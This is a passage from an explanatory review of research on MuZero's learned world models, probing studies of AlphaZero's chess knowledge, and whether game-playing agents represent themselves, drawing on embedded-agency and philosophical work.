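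In a Gomoku search tree, the decoder produced clear boards for legal positions and blurred ones after illegal moves, such as placing a stone on an occupied point. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the predicted value still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the predicted value stayed accurate for about ten moves past the end of the game. MuZero had therefore learned, as its designers intended, that moves after the end don't change the result.

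Search can also reduce the effect of inaccurate predictions by averaging them. In Go, the error of a single predicted value grew with depth, but the average of 15 or 30 successive values was much more accurate because overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled out. Averaging doesn't help when the errors are all in the same direction. In Pong, averaging made no noticeable difference, although the errors stayed within a limited range.

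These pictures are weaker evidence about ordinary MuZero than they might seem. The reconstruction loss trained h and g as well as the decoder, so h and g learned to keep whatever the decoder needed in the latent states. A clear board shows that MuZero can store the position without playing worse, but ordinary MuZero might not store it. The problem is greatest in Atari. Guei and colleagues found that in Breakout most of the pictures were wrong at reconstruction-loss weights of 15 or less and much better at 25 or more. The consistency loss also made them noticeably clearer. In Go the boards were clear at every weight tested, from 0.1 to 2, apart from some misplaced stones at the lower weights.

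Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by training their decoder separately, which left h and g unchanged. Their results suggest that ordinary training on Atari leaves much of the screen in h's encoding but far less in g's predictions, at least in a form that can be decoded.

### What search adds to play

A model can be inaccurate and still help the agent choose good actions. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that longer search kept helping MuZero in Go, where it matched the performance of a perfect simulator. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations per move, and scores declined slightly beyond that. Longer searches reach deeper into the tree, so errors in g can build up over more steps.

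Guei and colleagues found a similar pattern with their smaller agents. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent already scored almost perfectly. In Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations.

MuZero uses search to choose moves once it is trained, and during training to supply the policy targets and choose the actions that produce the data. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these uses by training MuZero with some of them switched off. They tested eight tasks, including two Atari games, 9x9 Go, simulated physical control and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. In the table, 0% is the score of an untrained policy and 100% that of full MuZero.

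| Use of full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| None (one step of look-ahead for the training targets) | 46.7% |
| Training targets only | 68.5% |
| Choosing actions during training only | 66.7% |
| Both of these | 90.3% |
| Both of these, and choosing actions after training | 100% |

Most of the benefit of search came during training. Agents trained with search usually lost little when it was removed afterwards, because their policies had learned from its results. The main exceptions were Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum. Without search after training, the Go agent's win rate against a strong amateur program fell from 72% to 40%, and the Acrobot agent's score fell to about a third. When Hamrick and colleagues limited search during training to two steps, the agents still learned reasonably good policies, even in Go and Sokoban.

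They also replaced the learned model with the real simulator in trained agents. If errors in g were holding the agents back, this should have helped a great deal, but the median gain was only about 2 percentage points. Ms. Pac-Man was an exception, where scores more than doubled after 625 simulations. The simulator had an unfair advantage there because it tracks when the ghosts stop being edible, which the agent's four input frames don't show.

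Another experiment replaced Monte Carlo tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action whether or not the policy favours it. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, trying each possible action once and picking the one with the highest predicted value was much worse than following the policy. The simulator's predictions were exact, so the errors had to come from f, which gave some unlikely actions values that were far too high. He et al. had removed f's values and found that h and g become less accurate away from the agent's usual behaviour, and the breadth-first result shows that f also becomes less accurate there.

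Planning also didn't help much in new surroundings. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of a simplified Pac-Man game and tested them on unfamiliar ones. Searching with the learned model improved scores slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they fell sharply. Searching with the real simulator worked somewhat better, but the agents still scored far below others that had trained on the new type of maze.

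When some of the earlier experiments were repeated with a loss for reconstructing observations, agents usually started to learn sooner and the model became slightly more accurate, but the final scores and the role of planning hardly changed.

### Faithful latent models

A stricter standard for latent models comes from Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*. They did not test MuZero. Let e(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, T(s, a) the true next state after action a, and g the learned dynamics function. They call a model faithful if, for every state and action,

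g(e(s), a) = e(T(s, a))

and if no two different states share a latent state. The equation means that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as waiting for the real next state and encoding it. De Vries and colleagues had found that MuZero's two paths disagree in just this way, although they compared them by plotting and did not calculate a score.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider calculate a score they call latent rollout consistency. They start from an encoded state, use the model to predict several steps ahead under recorded actions, and compare the result with the encoding of what happened. A score of 100% means perfect agreement, and 0% means the model does no better than always predicting the average latent state. They also train probes to read the physical state from the latent state, because if every situation had the same latent state, that state would be easy to predict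 but useless.

The study tested three systems on simple control tasks. DreamerV3 learns from rewards and from reconstructing its observations. TD-MPC2 learns from rewards without reconstruction. LeWM learns only to predict its own next latent state, with no reward, and a separate planner uses the model. Each system had one version trained on images and another trained on the exact physical state.

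DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 could earn high rewards even when their predictions were inaccurate. On a CartPole task in which the agent must first swing the pole upright, a version of TD-MPC2 given a single image and the true velocities scored 865, almost as much as the version given the full physical state, which scored 878. Its consistency was 79.5% after ten steps but only 5.0% after 30 steps, or about 0.6 seconds of simulated time. LeWM, by contrast, reached 96.7% consistency after ten steps when given three images but scored only 151, compared with 757 when given the physical state. Swinging the pole up takes longer than LeWM could predict accurately.

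Part of the problem was that a single image doesn't show velocity. When TD-MPC2 had three images, adding the true velocities raised its ten-step consistency from 29.6% to 80.8% but changed its reward little.

The task-trained systems' low scores don't necessarily mean that their models fail where they are needed. The test used random actions to cover a wide range of situations, so DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 had to predict behaviour unlike their own trained policies. LeWM had an easier test, since half of its training data came from random actions. The measure also counts errors in parts of the latent state that may not affect any decision. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider gave a planner the true CartPole dynamics and added noise only to the encoder, consistency collapsed, but the reward could remain high.

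MuZero's training does less than TD-MPC2's to make the model satisfy the equation, because its loss doesn't compare predicted and encoded latent states. It also doesn't require every state to have its own latent state. A model that gave the same latent state to screens with and without a harmless person would fail the definition but could still plan perfectly. Kim makes the related point that the same probe can't evaluate both a latent state meant for forecasting and one meant for choosing actions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that success at a task implies an accurate model, and don't claim that all latent models fail in the same way.

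### Poor models, or good enough where the agent goes

These results may mean that MuZero's models are poor and that the agent succeeds for other reasons, as He and colleagues tend to think. They suggest that the model may help mainly by improving how the network represents values and policies, with look-ahead playing a limited part. The failed searches in Lunar Lander and Breakout support this view, as do the errors on the agent's own policy.

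Ordinary MuZero can also miss information that would improve its play. In *SkyNet*, Haile (2026) trained a version for Skyjo, a card game in which many cards lie face down. This version also predicted the winner and the players' final ranks, and it won up to 75.3% of its games against ordinary MuZero at the same stage of training. The extra predictions may not account for the whole difference, because the new version also received information about which player's prospects it was judging. MuZero's designers had not intended it for games with hidden information.

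On the other reading, the models are good enough in the situations that the agent reaches and the search explores. The strongest evidence is MuZero's performance in Go, where search matters a great deal. A poor model should fall behind a perfect simulator as the search grows longer, but MuZero's did not. The small gain from using the real simulator in Hamrick and colleagues' experiments is weaker support. In most of their tasks, the policy alone did almost as well as full MuZero, so even a perfect model could improve the score only slightly.

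The second reading fits the board games better. In Atari, the models seem adequate for short look-ahead and for producing training targets, but not for long searches. The results of He et al. don't contradict this, since they come from two small control tasks and one Atari game.

On both readings, the model's accuracy depends on the agent's experience. If an agent never enters the left-hand corridor, its model can be wrong about the person there without lowering its score, because the policy gives the left turn such a low probability that the search rarely explores it.

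## What probing finds inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero searches with an exact simulator, so its only learned part is the network that predicts policy and value. Researchers have studied the chess version of this network with probes, which are small predictors trained to read a chosen fact from the network's internal activations. They have found a good deal of information about chess. Whether these findings show that the network represents only the board depends on what a probe can detect.

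### A sparse linear probe and its controls

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched an AlphaZero network for ideas that human players and conventional chess programs use. The network has 20 main layers, each with 16,384 activations, or 256 per square of the board. Its input is 7,616 numbers that encode the pieces in the current position and the previous seven, repeated positions, castling rights, the side to move and two move counters.

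"Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero" defines a concept as any function that turns the network's input into a number. The number might be 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise, the difference in pawns between the two sides, or the score that Stockfish gives the position. A program can calculate all of these, so nobody has to label positions by hand.

To look for a concept in a layer, they trained a linear probe,

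g(z) = w · z + b

where z is the layer's activations, w a list of 16,384 weights and b a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise

average of (g(z) − c)² + λ‖w‖₁

where c is the true value of the concept and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored. The second term makes the probe sparse. It pushes weights to zero, so the probe has to manage with a small part of the layer. For yes-or-no concepts, a further function squeezes the output to between 0 and 1. AlphaZero's own weights stay fixed throughout.

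The probe is deliberately simple. A large network could learn to find forks and pins from the piece positions by itself, so its success would reveal little about AlphaZero. A sparse linear probe can only take a weighted sum of some of the activations, so it succeeds only if AlphaZero has already computed most of what is needed to detect forks and pins.

McGrath and colleagues scored each probe on positions it had not trained on, using

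r² = 1 − Σ(c − g(z))² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average value of the concept. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescaled the accuracy, so that 50% correct scores 0 and 90% correct scores 0.8.

A high probe score can be misleading, so the researchers ran three controls. First, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw input. It could already count each player's pieces there, so finding piece counts deeper in the network doesn't show that the network learned to compute them. They also probed the network before any training, in case mixing 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 was enough to make a concept easier to read. Finally, they gave the probe random labels to check that it wasn't finding patterns in noise, and it scored zero in every layer.

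A linear probe can do better on a later layer than on the raw input, even though the later layer has no extra information about the position. The network computes every activation from the input, so it can lose information but not add any. It can, however, put information into a form that a linear probe can use. For example, the piece positions determine whether White can take Black's queen, but working that out requires checking lines of movement and the pieces that block them. If a linear probe fails on the input and succeeds after six layers, those six layers have done the checking.

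### Chess concepts by layer and training step

McGrath and colleagues took positions from 100,000 games sampled from ChessBase, a large archive of human play. They removed duplicates, then drew up to 100,000 positions to train each probe and 30,000 to test it. They took some concepts from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, such as material, mobility, king safety and threats, and programmed another 116, including forks, pins, contested files and many features of pawn structure. They trained a separate probe for each concept at every layer, using versions of the network saved across a million training steps, so the results show where in the network a concept becomes readable and when in training this starts.

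For many concepts, probe scores are low in every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rise quickly through the early layers and level off by about the tenth. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2021), the longer preprint of the same study, reports an r² above 0.75 for Stockfish's total score after ten layers, from 64,000 steps onward. This means the probe's squared error was less than a quarter of what guessing the average would give. AlphaZero never trained on Stockfish's scores or on human games. A second training run produced very similar results.

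The network's play changed in the same period. For the first 25,000 steps, its policy gave all opening moves roughly equal probability. By 60,000 steps, it gave 80% of the probability to four standard replies to the king's pawn opening and 20% to the other 16. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, compared games between saved versions before he saw the probing results. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the one from 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to the earlier version's crude estimates of what pieces are worth.

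McGrath and colleagues also predicted the network's value from concepts, using v ≈ tanh(w · c + b), where c is now a list of concept scores. Material and space were the first concepts to receive weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 training steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility became clearly different from zero only after 8,000 steps and grew substantially from 32,000 steps onward. When the researchers used only differences in piece counts, the weights settled close to the piece values in chess manuals after 128,000 steps.

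One of the custom concepts is whether the opponent could deliver checkmate in one move. This depends on the result of a move the opponent has not made. The probe's score for this concept keeps rising through the whole network, while the scores for most other concepts level off halfway. McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network itself calculates at least one move ahead, before the tree search starts.

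The probe's mistakes support this. In the 12 positions where the probe most overrated White compared with Stockfish, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish 8 can ignore a pending capture in its evaluation because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to account for the moves still to come.

Each layer combines information only from nearby squares, so the network needs several layers to compute a bishop's path across the board. McGrath and colleagues analyzed recurring activation patterns and found one in the first layer that marked diagonal moves of at most three squares. This helps explain why threats become easier to detect over several layers, because captures by nearby pieces show up before captures from a distance.

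The probes could not read out some other concepts. The number of pawns on squares of the same colour as a bishop scored poorly even at its best, and a few concepts stayed near zero in every layer. A disproportionate number of these failures involved pawns. The network may lack these concepts, but the probe's sparsity may also explain the low scores, because a board usually has more pawns than any other type of piece and a pawn concept may need many weights. McGrath and colleagues give a similar example in which the network marks a capturable queen on whichever square it occupies. A sparse probe might use only the squares where queens are most often in danger, and so score below 1 even though the network contains all the information.

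Human concepts also fit the early layers better than the late ones. Scores for threats and for Stockfish's material term peak early in a well-trained network and then fall, so later layers either discard this information or encode it in a way that a linear probe can't detect. Most of the recurring patterns in the later layers remain unexplained. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Accuracy in detecting concepts such as control of the centre fell from up to 85% in its early layers to between 50 and 65% in deeper ones.

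### Concepts that no one had named

A probe finds only what its designer thought to look for. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that human players lack. They started from positions where two late versions of the program, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. For each position, they compared the line of play that the search favoured with lines it had examined and rated lower.

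They then looked for a direction v in the network's activations that separates the favoured line from the rejected ones. At each step, v · z should be higher for the favoured line than for a rejected one, where z is the layer's activations at that step. (If a plan is meant to prevent something, v · z should be lower for the favoured line.) Many directions may satisfy these conditions, so the method picks the sparsest, the one with the smallest ‖v‖₁. Schut and colleagues call the result a concept vector. Other positions whose favoured and rejected lines fit the same vector serve as examples of the concept.

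The researchers searched two late layers because the activations there suggested that AlphaZero's games contained something human games did not. In the last of the 20 main layers, activations from 17,184 AlphaZero positions varied in 8,269 independent directions, compared with 7,857 for positions from grandmaster games. The raw inputs varied in nearly the same number of directions, 728 for AlphaZero's games and 730 for the human games.

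Most candidate vectors are useless or already familiar, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. The concept passed only if the earlier version learned more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

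The other filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if activation patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct its vector more accurately than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all of whom had held world championship titles, then tried to learn the surviving concepts. Each first attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, without any explanation in words. Finally, they attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

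| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Of the 13 concepts, the players improved on eight, did equally well on three and got worse on two. In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice work.

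Everyone in the study received the teaching, so its effect can't be separated from differences in puzzle difficulty. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the players may have learned only to look for stranger moves in general. They call the result a proof of concept, and four people and about a hundred answers can't support much more than that. The result for the student networks is firmer because they could compare training on a concept with training on random positions.

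An AlphaZero network can encode dozens of human chess concepts, and some that humans lack, and still misjudge positions. After the first moves of the Ruy Lopez, a classic opening, Black has two replies that many experts consider equally good. One of McGrath and colleagues' trained networks gave them probabilities of 92.8% and 2.0%, and another gave them 5.5% and 89.2%. The policy guides the search, so each network steers it away from a good reply. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the teaching study, also cites work by Lan and colleagues (2022) on AlphaZero's susceptibility to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make a program go wrong.

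### Information that the network uses

Even a perfect probe score doesn't show that AlphaZero uses a concept to choose its moves. Each of its layers adds something to the output of the layer before, so information can pass through the network without affecting the result. The probe may also have found a different fact that correlates with the concept. Testing on new positions doesn't rule this out if the correlation holds there too.

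Stockfish's imbalance term adjusts the material count for particular combinations of pieces. McGrath and colleagues could read it from AlphaZero's early layers but not from the last one, and it received almost no weight when they predicted the network's value estimate from concepts. The network may use it for some intermediate step, but it doesn't seem to feed directly into the evaluation.

To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change either the board or the network's activations and see whether the output changes. Changing the board is awkward because one edit can alter two concepts at once. For example, if a queen is shielding its own king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the activations directly, though McGrath and colleagues warn that this can put the network into a state that no real position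 would produce. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues amplified concept vectors inside AlphaZero and its moves changed, which is better evidence that the network uses those concepts than any probe score.

The most detailed evidence of this kind comes from Leela Chess Zero, the open reconstruction of AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied its policy network without search, on 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not. A probe could predict the square where the player's second move in the winning line would land, after the opponent's reply, with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a randomly initialised network. Replacing the activations on that square with those from a slightly altered position reduced the odds of the correct first move, on average by enough to lower a 50%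 probability to 13%. The same change on almost any other square had a much smaller effect. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found similar signs for the player's third move, weak ones for the fourth, and evidence that the network considers alternative lines. Both studies used puzzles that reward looking ahead, so they don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions.

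### What the input rules out

All these studies found information about chess positions and possible moves. The probing results don't show that AlphaZero represents nothing else, because McGrath and colleagues defined a concept as a function of the network's input, which describes a chess game. Under that definition, their 116 custom concepts were all about the game, and adding more would not have changed that.

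The method of Schut and colleagues needs no list of human concepts, but it has a similar restriction. It compares a favoured line of play with a rejected one from the same starting position, so it can find only what differs between sequences of chess positions. An engineer's presence in the room would be the same for both lines, so that fact can't distinguish them.

A better argument for the same conclusion, at least for facts about the present situation, doesn't require a probe. Like MuZero with the person behind the wall, AlphaZero can't distinguish situations that give it the same input. Suppose it receives the same input on two evenings, and an engineer shuts it down on only one of them. Its activations are identical on both evenings, so any probe for the shutdown must produce the same output both times and be wrong once.

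If a shutdown follows that input 30% of the time, the best possible probe always predicts "no shutdown" and is right 70% of the time. Someone who knew only the 30% figure could do just as well without seeing the activations. The same limit applies to any probe, however large, and to any later use the program makes of those activations.

A probe can still pick up a fact that leaves traces in the input, as the hidden person's shadow did. If engineers stopped only games that had gone on too long, for example, a probe could use the move counter to predict better than chance which games they would stop.

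The same reasoning applies to every latent state in MuZero's search, because only h receives input from the game. Listing such a program's inputs is the first step in finding out what it could represent about its present circumstances. Probing then shows which of the available facts the network has kept or worked out.

### Facts built into the weights

Facts that never change don't have to arrive through the input. AlphaZero's knowledge of how knights move and what a queen is worth, for example, is in its weights. The two networks that prefer different replies in the Ruy Lopez receive the same position, so the difference must lie in their weights.

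The argument from identical inputs therefore doesn't rule out the network learning facts that were the same in every training game. If the engineers had set a rule that ended every game after exactly 200 moves, the network could have learned to play accordingly without any signal that the rule existed, just as it learns how knights move.

Probing can't settle the matter either, because a probe needs a label that varies. If c has the same value for every position, the probe can set all its weights to zero and b to that value, and it will be right every time without using the activations. The r² score is then zero divided by zero, because both sums in its formula are zero. For a yes-or-no fact, half of the examples must have the opposite answer, and nobody could assemble that half.

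Researchers have to look for constants in other ways. McGrath and colleagues recovered the worth of each piece by comparing the network's values across many positions with different pieces on the board. Researchers can also vary the constant between training runs. They have already used AlphaZero to try out chess variants that Kramnik proposed, and comparing networks trained under different rules would show how each rule affects their policies and values. The same comparison would work for a fact about training, such as how many simulations the search runs for each move.

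A difference between the networks would show that the fact had influenced their weights, but would not by itself show that they represent it. The way knights move influences the weights, and the network also applies the rule correctly in new positions. The number of simulations used in training influences the weights too, because the policy learns from the search's results, but the network could still be unable to predict what would happen if that number doubled. To plan around a constant fact, a program needs a model whose predictions would change if the fact were different.

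### Probing for a fact outside the game

To test whether a game-playing network represents something outside the game, such as whether an operator is about to stop it, researchers would need examples of both cases. The network's input would have to include some sign of the difference, and the examples would otherwise have to be alike, ideally the same board position with and without the sign.

Matching matters because labels that seem to be about something else can be predicted from the board. For example, if researchers labelled positions from AlphaZero's own games by whether they came from the first 25,000 steps of training, a probe could easily beat chance using only information about the chess moves, since the early games open almost at random and later ones mostly follow standard openings. McGrath and colleagues avoided a related problem by testing every version of the network on the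 same human games.

The raw-input control would be just as important, because if the sign were a single extra number in the input, a probe could read it there perfectly. A high score in later layers would then show only that the network had passed the number along. A more informative label would combine the sign with the position, such as whether White can force checkmate before the stop comes. A linear probe could not read this from the raw input, so success in a later layer would mean that the network had computed what the stop implies for the game.

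Researchers could then switch the sign on and off while keeping the board fixed, and see whether the policy and value change. If the sign reached the input, the boards matched, and even flexible probes did no better than chance at detecting the sign, the network would have discarded information it could have kept.

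## In what senses these agents represent themselves

Researchers use "self-model" for at least three things. An agent may represent the thing it controls, such as a paddle on a screen. It may predict its own later choices (self-prediction). Or it may have an embedded self-model, which means that its model of the world includes the agent itself as a system that has a location and parts and can break or change. AlphaZero and MuZero keep track of what they control and predict their own choices very well, but they can do both without an embedded self-model.

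### The part of the game that the agent controls

In the Atari game Freeway, the player steers a chicken across a road full of cars. Only the chicken responds to the joystick. Choi, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to find the responsive part of the screen without ever telling it where that part was. The network received two successive screens and had to work out which action the agent had taken between them. It divided the screen into a 9 by 9 grid, scored the possible actions separately from each cell, and added up the scores:

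total score of action a = Σ α(i,j) · e(i,j,a)

Here e(i,j,a) is the score that cell (i,j) gives to action a, and α(i,j) is the weight of that cell, with all weights adding up to 1. The cars drive the same way whatever the agent does, so their cells carry no information about its action, and training shifts the weight to the chicken's cells.

Choi and colleagues compared the cell with the most weight to the character's true position, which they read from the console's memory. In four games, the network was usually off by one or two cells. In Montezuma's Revenge, the error rose when the agent first reached a new room, then fell again. The method gets no information about the character's position when actions have no effect, for example in the middle of a jump.

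The location was useful for exploration. Choi and colleagues gave the agent a bonus that shrank each time it returned to the same place in the same circumstances. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, this raised the score of a standard model-free method from 13 to 6,635. (MuZero, which has neither the location network nor the bonus, scored 0 in that game.)

Choi and colleagues call this self-localization and connect it with self-awareness in animals. That description is generous, because the network has learned which pixels respond to actions. If someone rewired the joystick to drive one of the cars, further training would move the weight to that car. The program is also separate from the chicken, and keeps running when a car hits it.

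In Breakout, the action "left" moves the paddle but not the ball, and MuZero's dynamics function g has to capture this to predict rewards. Training therefore favours encoding the paddle's position, but the latent state doesn't have to mark the paddle as the object the agent controls, because g itself can move the paddle according to the action and the ball according to its speed. A decoder that redraws the screen would not detect such a mark even if there were one.

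In chess, the input format marks which pieces are the network's own, so the network never has to infer this. McGrath and colleagues describe an input with six layers for the pieces of the side to move and six for the opponent's. The program also turns the board around when Black is to move, so the network always receives the position from the mover's side of the board.

Which pieces count as "its own" changes with every move, however. Suppose AlphaZero is playing White against a person. At positions in its search tree where White has just moved, the network receives Black's pieces as its own and estimates Black's chances. The network represents the side to move, and it evaluates both sides in the same way, whoever is playing them.

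### Predicting its own choices

Schrittwieser and colleagues define MuZero's policy output as a prediction of the agent's own behaviour:

pₖ ≈ π(next action | observations so far, k further actions)

where π is the policy that selects the real actions. Its training targets are search results, so when the trained network gives a policy for a position three moves ahead, it is forecasting a search that the program has not yet run.

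The value also depends on how the agent will behave. Suppose a chess position is won if the player finds five difficult moves in a row, and drawn otherwise. A player who finds each move 90% of the time wins 0.9⁵, or 59%, of such games. One who finds each move 99% of the time wins 95%. The same position therefore has a different correct value for each player.

How safe a situation is for MuZero can depend on a setting that engineers chose. While MuZero gathers data in Atari, it picks each action with a probability proportional to N^(1/T), where N is the number of simulations that began with that action. The designers set T to 1 for the first 500,000 training steps, 0.5 for the next 250,000 and 0.25 for the rest. If 40 of 50 simulations began with a good action and 10 with a blunder, the chance of picking the blunder is 20% when T is 1, 6% when T is 0.5 and 0.4% when T is 0.25. Any situation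 that offers such a blunder therefore becomes safer each time T drops, though the game hasn't changed.

MuZero's network doesn't receive T as an input, so it can't predict the drop. Its value predictions adjust only as games from the new setting enter the training data. The network doesn't receive the number of simulations per move either. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained several networks on Ms. Pac-Man with different numbers of simulations. Even six, fewer than the game's eight possible actions, were enough to learn an effective policy, and higher numbers produced better ones. Each network learned to predict the results of searches with its own number of simulations.

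The agent in these predictions is a mix of recent versions, because the stored games come from networks slightly older than the one in training. MuZero Reanalyze reduces the difference by running a fresh search for 80% of its training updates.

MuZero learns Go through self-play, with the same network and search choosing both sides' moves. When it is the opponent's turn, the prediction function f therefore predicts what MuZero would play in that position, even if the opponent is a person. As a result, MuZero may pass over a trap that most people would fall into, because f predicts the correct reply. Nothing in training requires f to distinguish what MuZero would play from what its opponent would play.

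A thought experiment suggests that the network doesn't have to represent the search, or represent the predictions as being about itself. Suppose someone copies every stored game and search result to a second computer and trains an identical network there, from the same starting weights and on the same examples in the same order. The second network has never played a game, and all its data come from another player. Yet the two networks end up with the same weights, apart from rounding errors.

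Both networks represent the same things, so no feature of either can depend on whether the searches were its own. They differ only in the setup around them, where just one of the two chooses the moves. The network may still look ahead to some extent internally, as Leela's does, but a calculation about the next few chess moves contains nothing about the program that performs it.

### The boundary between agent and environment

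The standard theory of reinforcement learning divides the world in two. In the notation of Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, the two parts are

π: history → probabilities of the next action

ν: history and action → probabilities of the next percept

where a percept is an observation together with a reward. The agent is π and the environment is ν. An agent that plans learns a model of ν, or of whatever part of it matters. The action enters that model from outside, and the model needs no account of where it came from. MuZero's g has this form, and it can be perfectly accurate without representing the program that chose the action.

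Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to show what this division leaves out. Alexei is playing a video game, which is a function from button presses to pictures. He can think about every possible game without thinking about himself, because he isn't in any of them. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change and has no fixed set of buttons and screens. She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a full model of it. She can think about and improve herself, and she is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her.

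AlphaZero plays chess from outside the game, as Alexei plays his video game. The computers it runs on are part of the physical world, as Emmy is, but AlphaZero's model covers only the game.

Alexei's position makes planning much simpler. Suppose an agent can take a $5 note or a $10 note and cares only about money. An agent like Alexei feeds each option into its model and picks the better result. An agent that models itself as part of the world might be able to work out in advance that it will take the $10. The probability of its taking the $5 is then zero, and the usual formula for what would follow breaks down:

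P(result | takes $5) = P(result and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0

Demski and Garrabrant show that some agents that reason by logical proof, when offered $5 or $10, can prove that taking the $10 would bring them nothing, and so take the $5. MuZero can't run into this problem, because its dynamics function g accepts an action as input however unlikely the agent is to choose it.

A very broad model of the world can still leave out the agent that uses it. The clearest case is AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. It is exactly defined, though no real computer could run it. AIXI considers every computer program that could turn its actions into its percepts. It discards any program that conflicts with what it has observed and gives each remaining program of length ℓ the weight 2^(−ℓ), so simpler explanations count for more. Then it takes the action with the highest expected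 reward.

AIXI's hypotheses cover every computable world, including worlds with cities, laboratories and data centres. But AIXI itself is not computable, so none of the programs it considers can contain an exact copy of it. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls it a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI's choices respond to what it observes, but it assumes that nothing in the environment could change the policy behind them. Knowing more about the world would not correct this, since AIXI already considers every computable world.

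### Perry's argument about constant facts

AIXI's omission follows from how Hutter defined it. The philosopher John Perry's 1986 paper *Thought without Representation* gives a more general reason why an agent might leave itself out. Perry imagines people who live in a place he calls Z-land. They never travel or hear from anywhere else, and they have no name for the place. When one of them says "it is raining", the others shut their windows and fetch umbrellas. The statement is true only if it is raining in Z-land, but the speakers don't need an idea of Z-land to use it well, because they only ever talk about rain there. In Perry's terms, their thoughts concern Z-land without being about it.

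They would need such an idea if the constant began to vary. For example, someone who calls a relative abroad has to keep track of whether it is raining here or there.

Perry's argument can be extended to game-playing programs. When MuZero gives a position a value of 0.59, that number is correct only if a player of a certain strength finishes the game. The value concerns MuZero in the way that the remark about rain concerns Z-land. Because the player is always MuZero or a close variant of it, the network does not need to represent who is playing.

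If the same network had to evaluate positions for players of very different strengths, it would need to distinguish them using some evidence of strength in its input. It would then have learned only that players differ, not which of them is choosing the current move.

The argument shows that a constant need not be represented, but that doesn't mean it isn't represented. The philosopher Beñat Esnaola also argues that many readers have misunderstood Perry's distinction. On Esnaola's reading, a thought can both concern something and be about it, and the unmentioned place is still part of what makes the thought true. So MuZero's values, which concern MuZero, may also be about it. Whether they are depends on what the network does with the information, and the example of the two computers is better evidence of that than anything in Perry.

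### Agents that treat their own actions as part of the world

For agents, the counterpart of the telephone call is meeting another agent like oneself. Meulemans and colleagues replace the separate functions π and ν with "universes", each of which describes the agent and its surroundings together, including how the agent learns. Their agent doesn't know which universe it is in. It predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and revises its beliefs after both.

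This matters because an agent's own choice can now be evidence about something else. Suppose two copies of a program must each cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent that takes the other's choice as given does better by defecting, whatever that choice is, but an agent that believes it faces an exact copy expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates.

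Philosophers disagree about whether this is rational, since cooperating doesn't cause the copy to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues defend it and argue that such similarities will be common, for example among AI systems built from the same base model. They also prove that agents of this kind come to predict one another correctly if each initially gives some probability to the true universe. That condition is hard to meet because each agent's hypotheses have to include other agents that form hypotheses about it.

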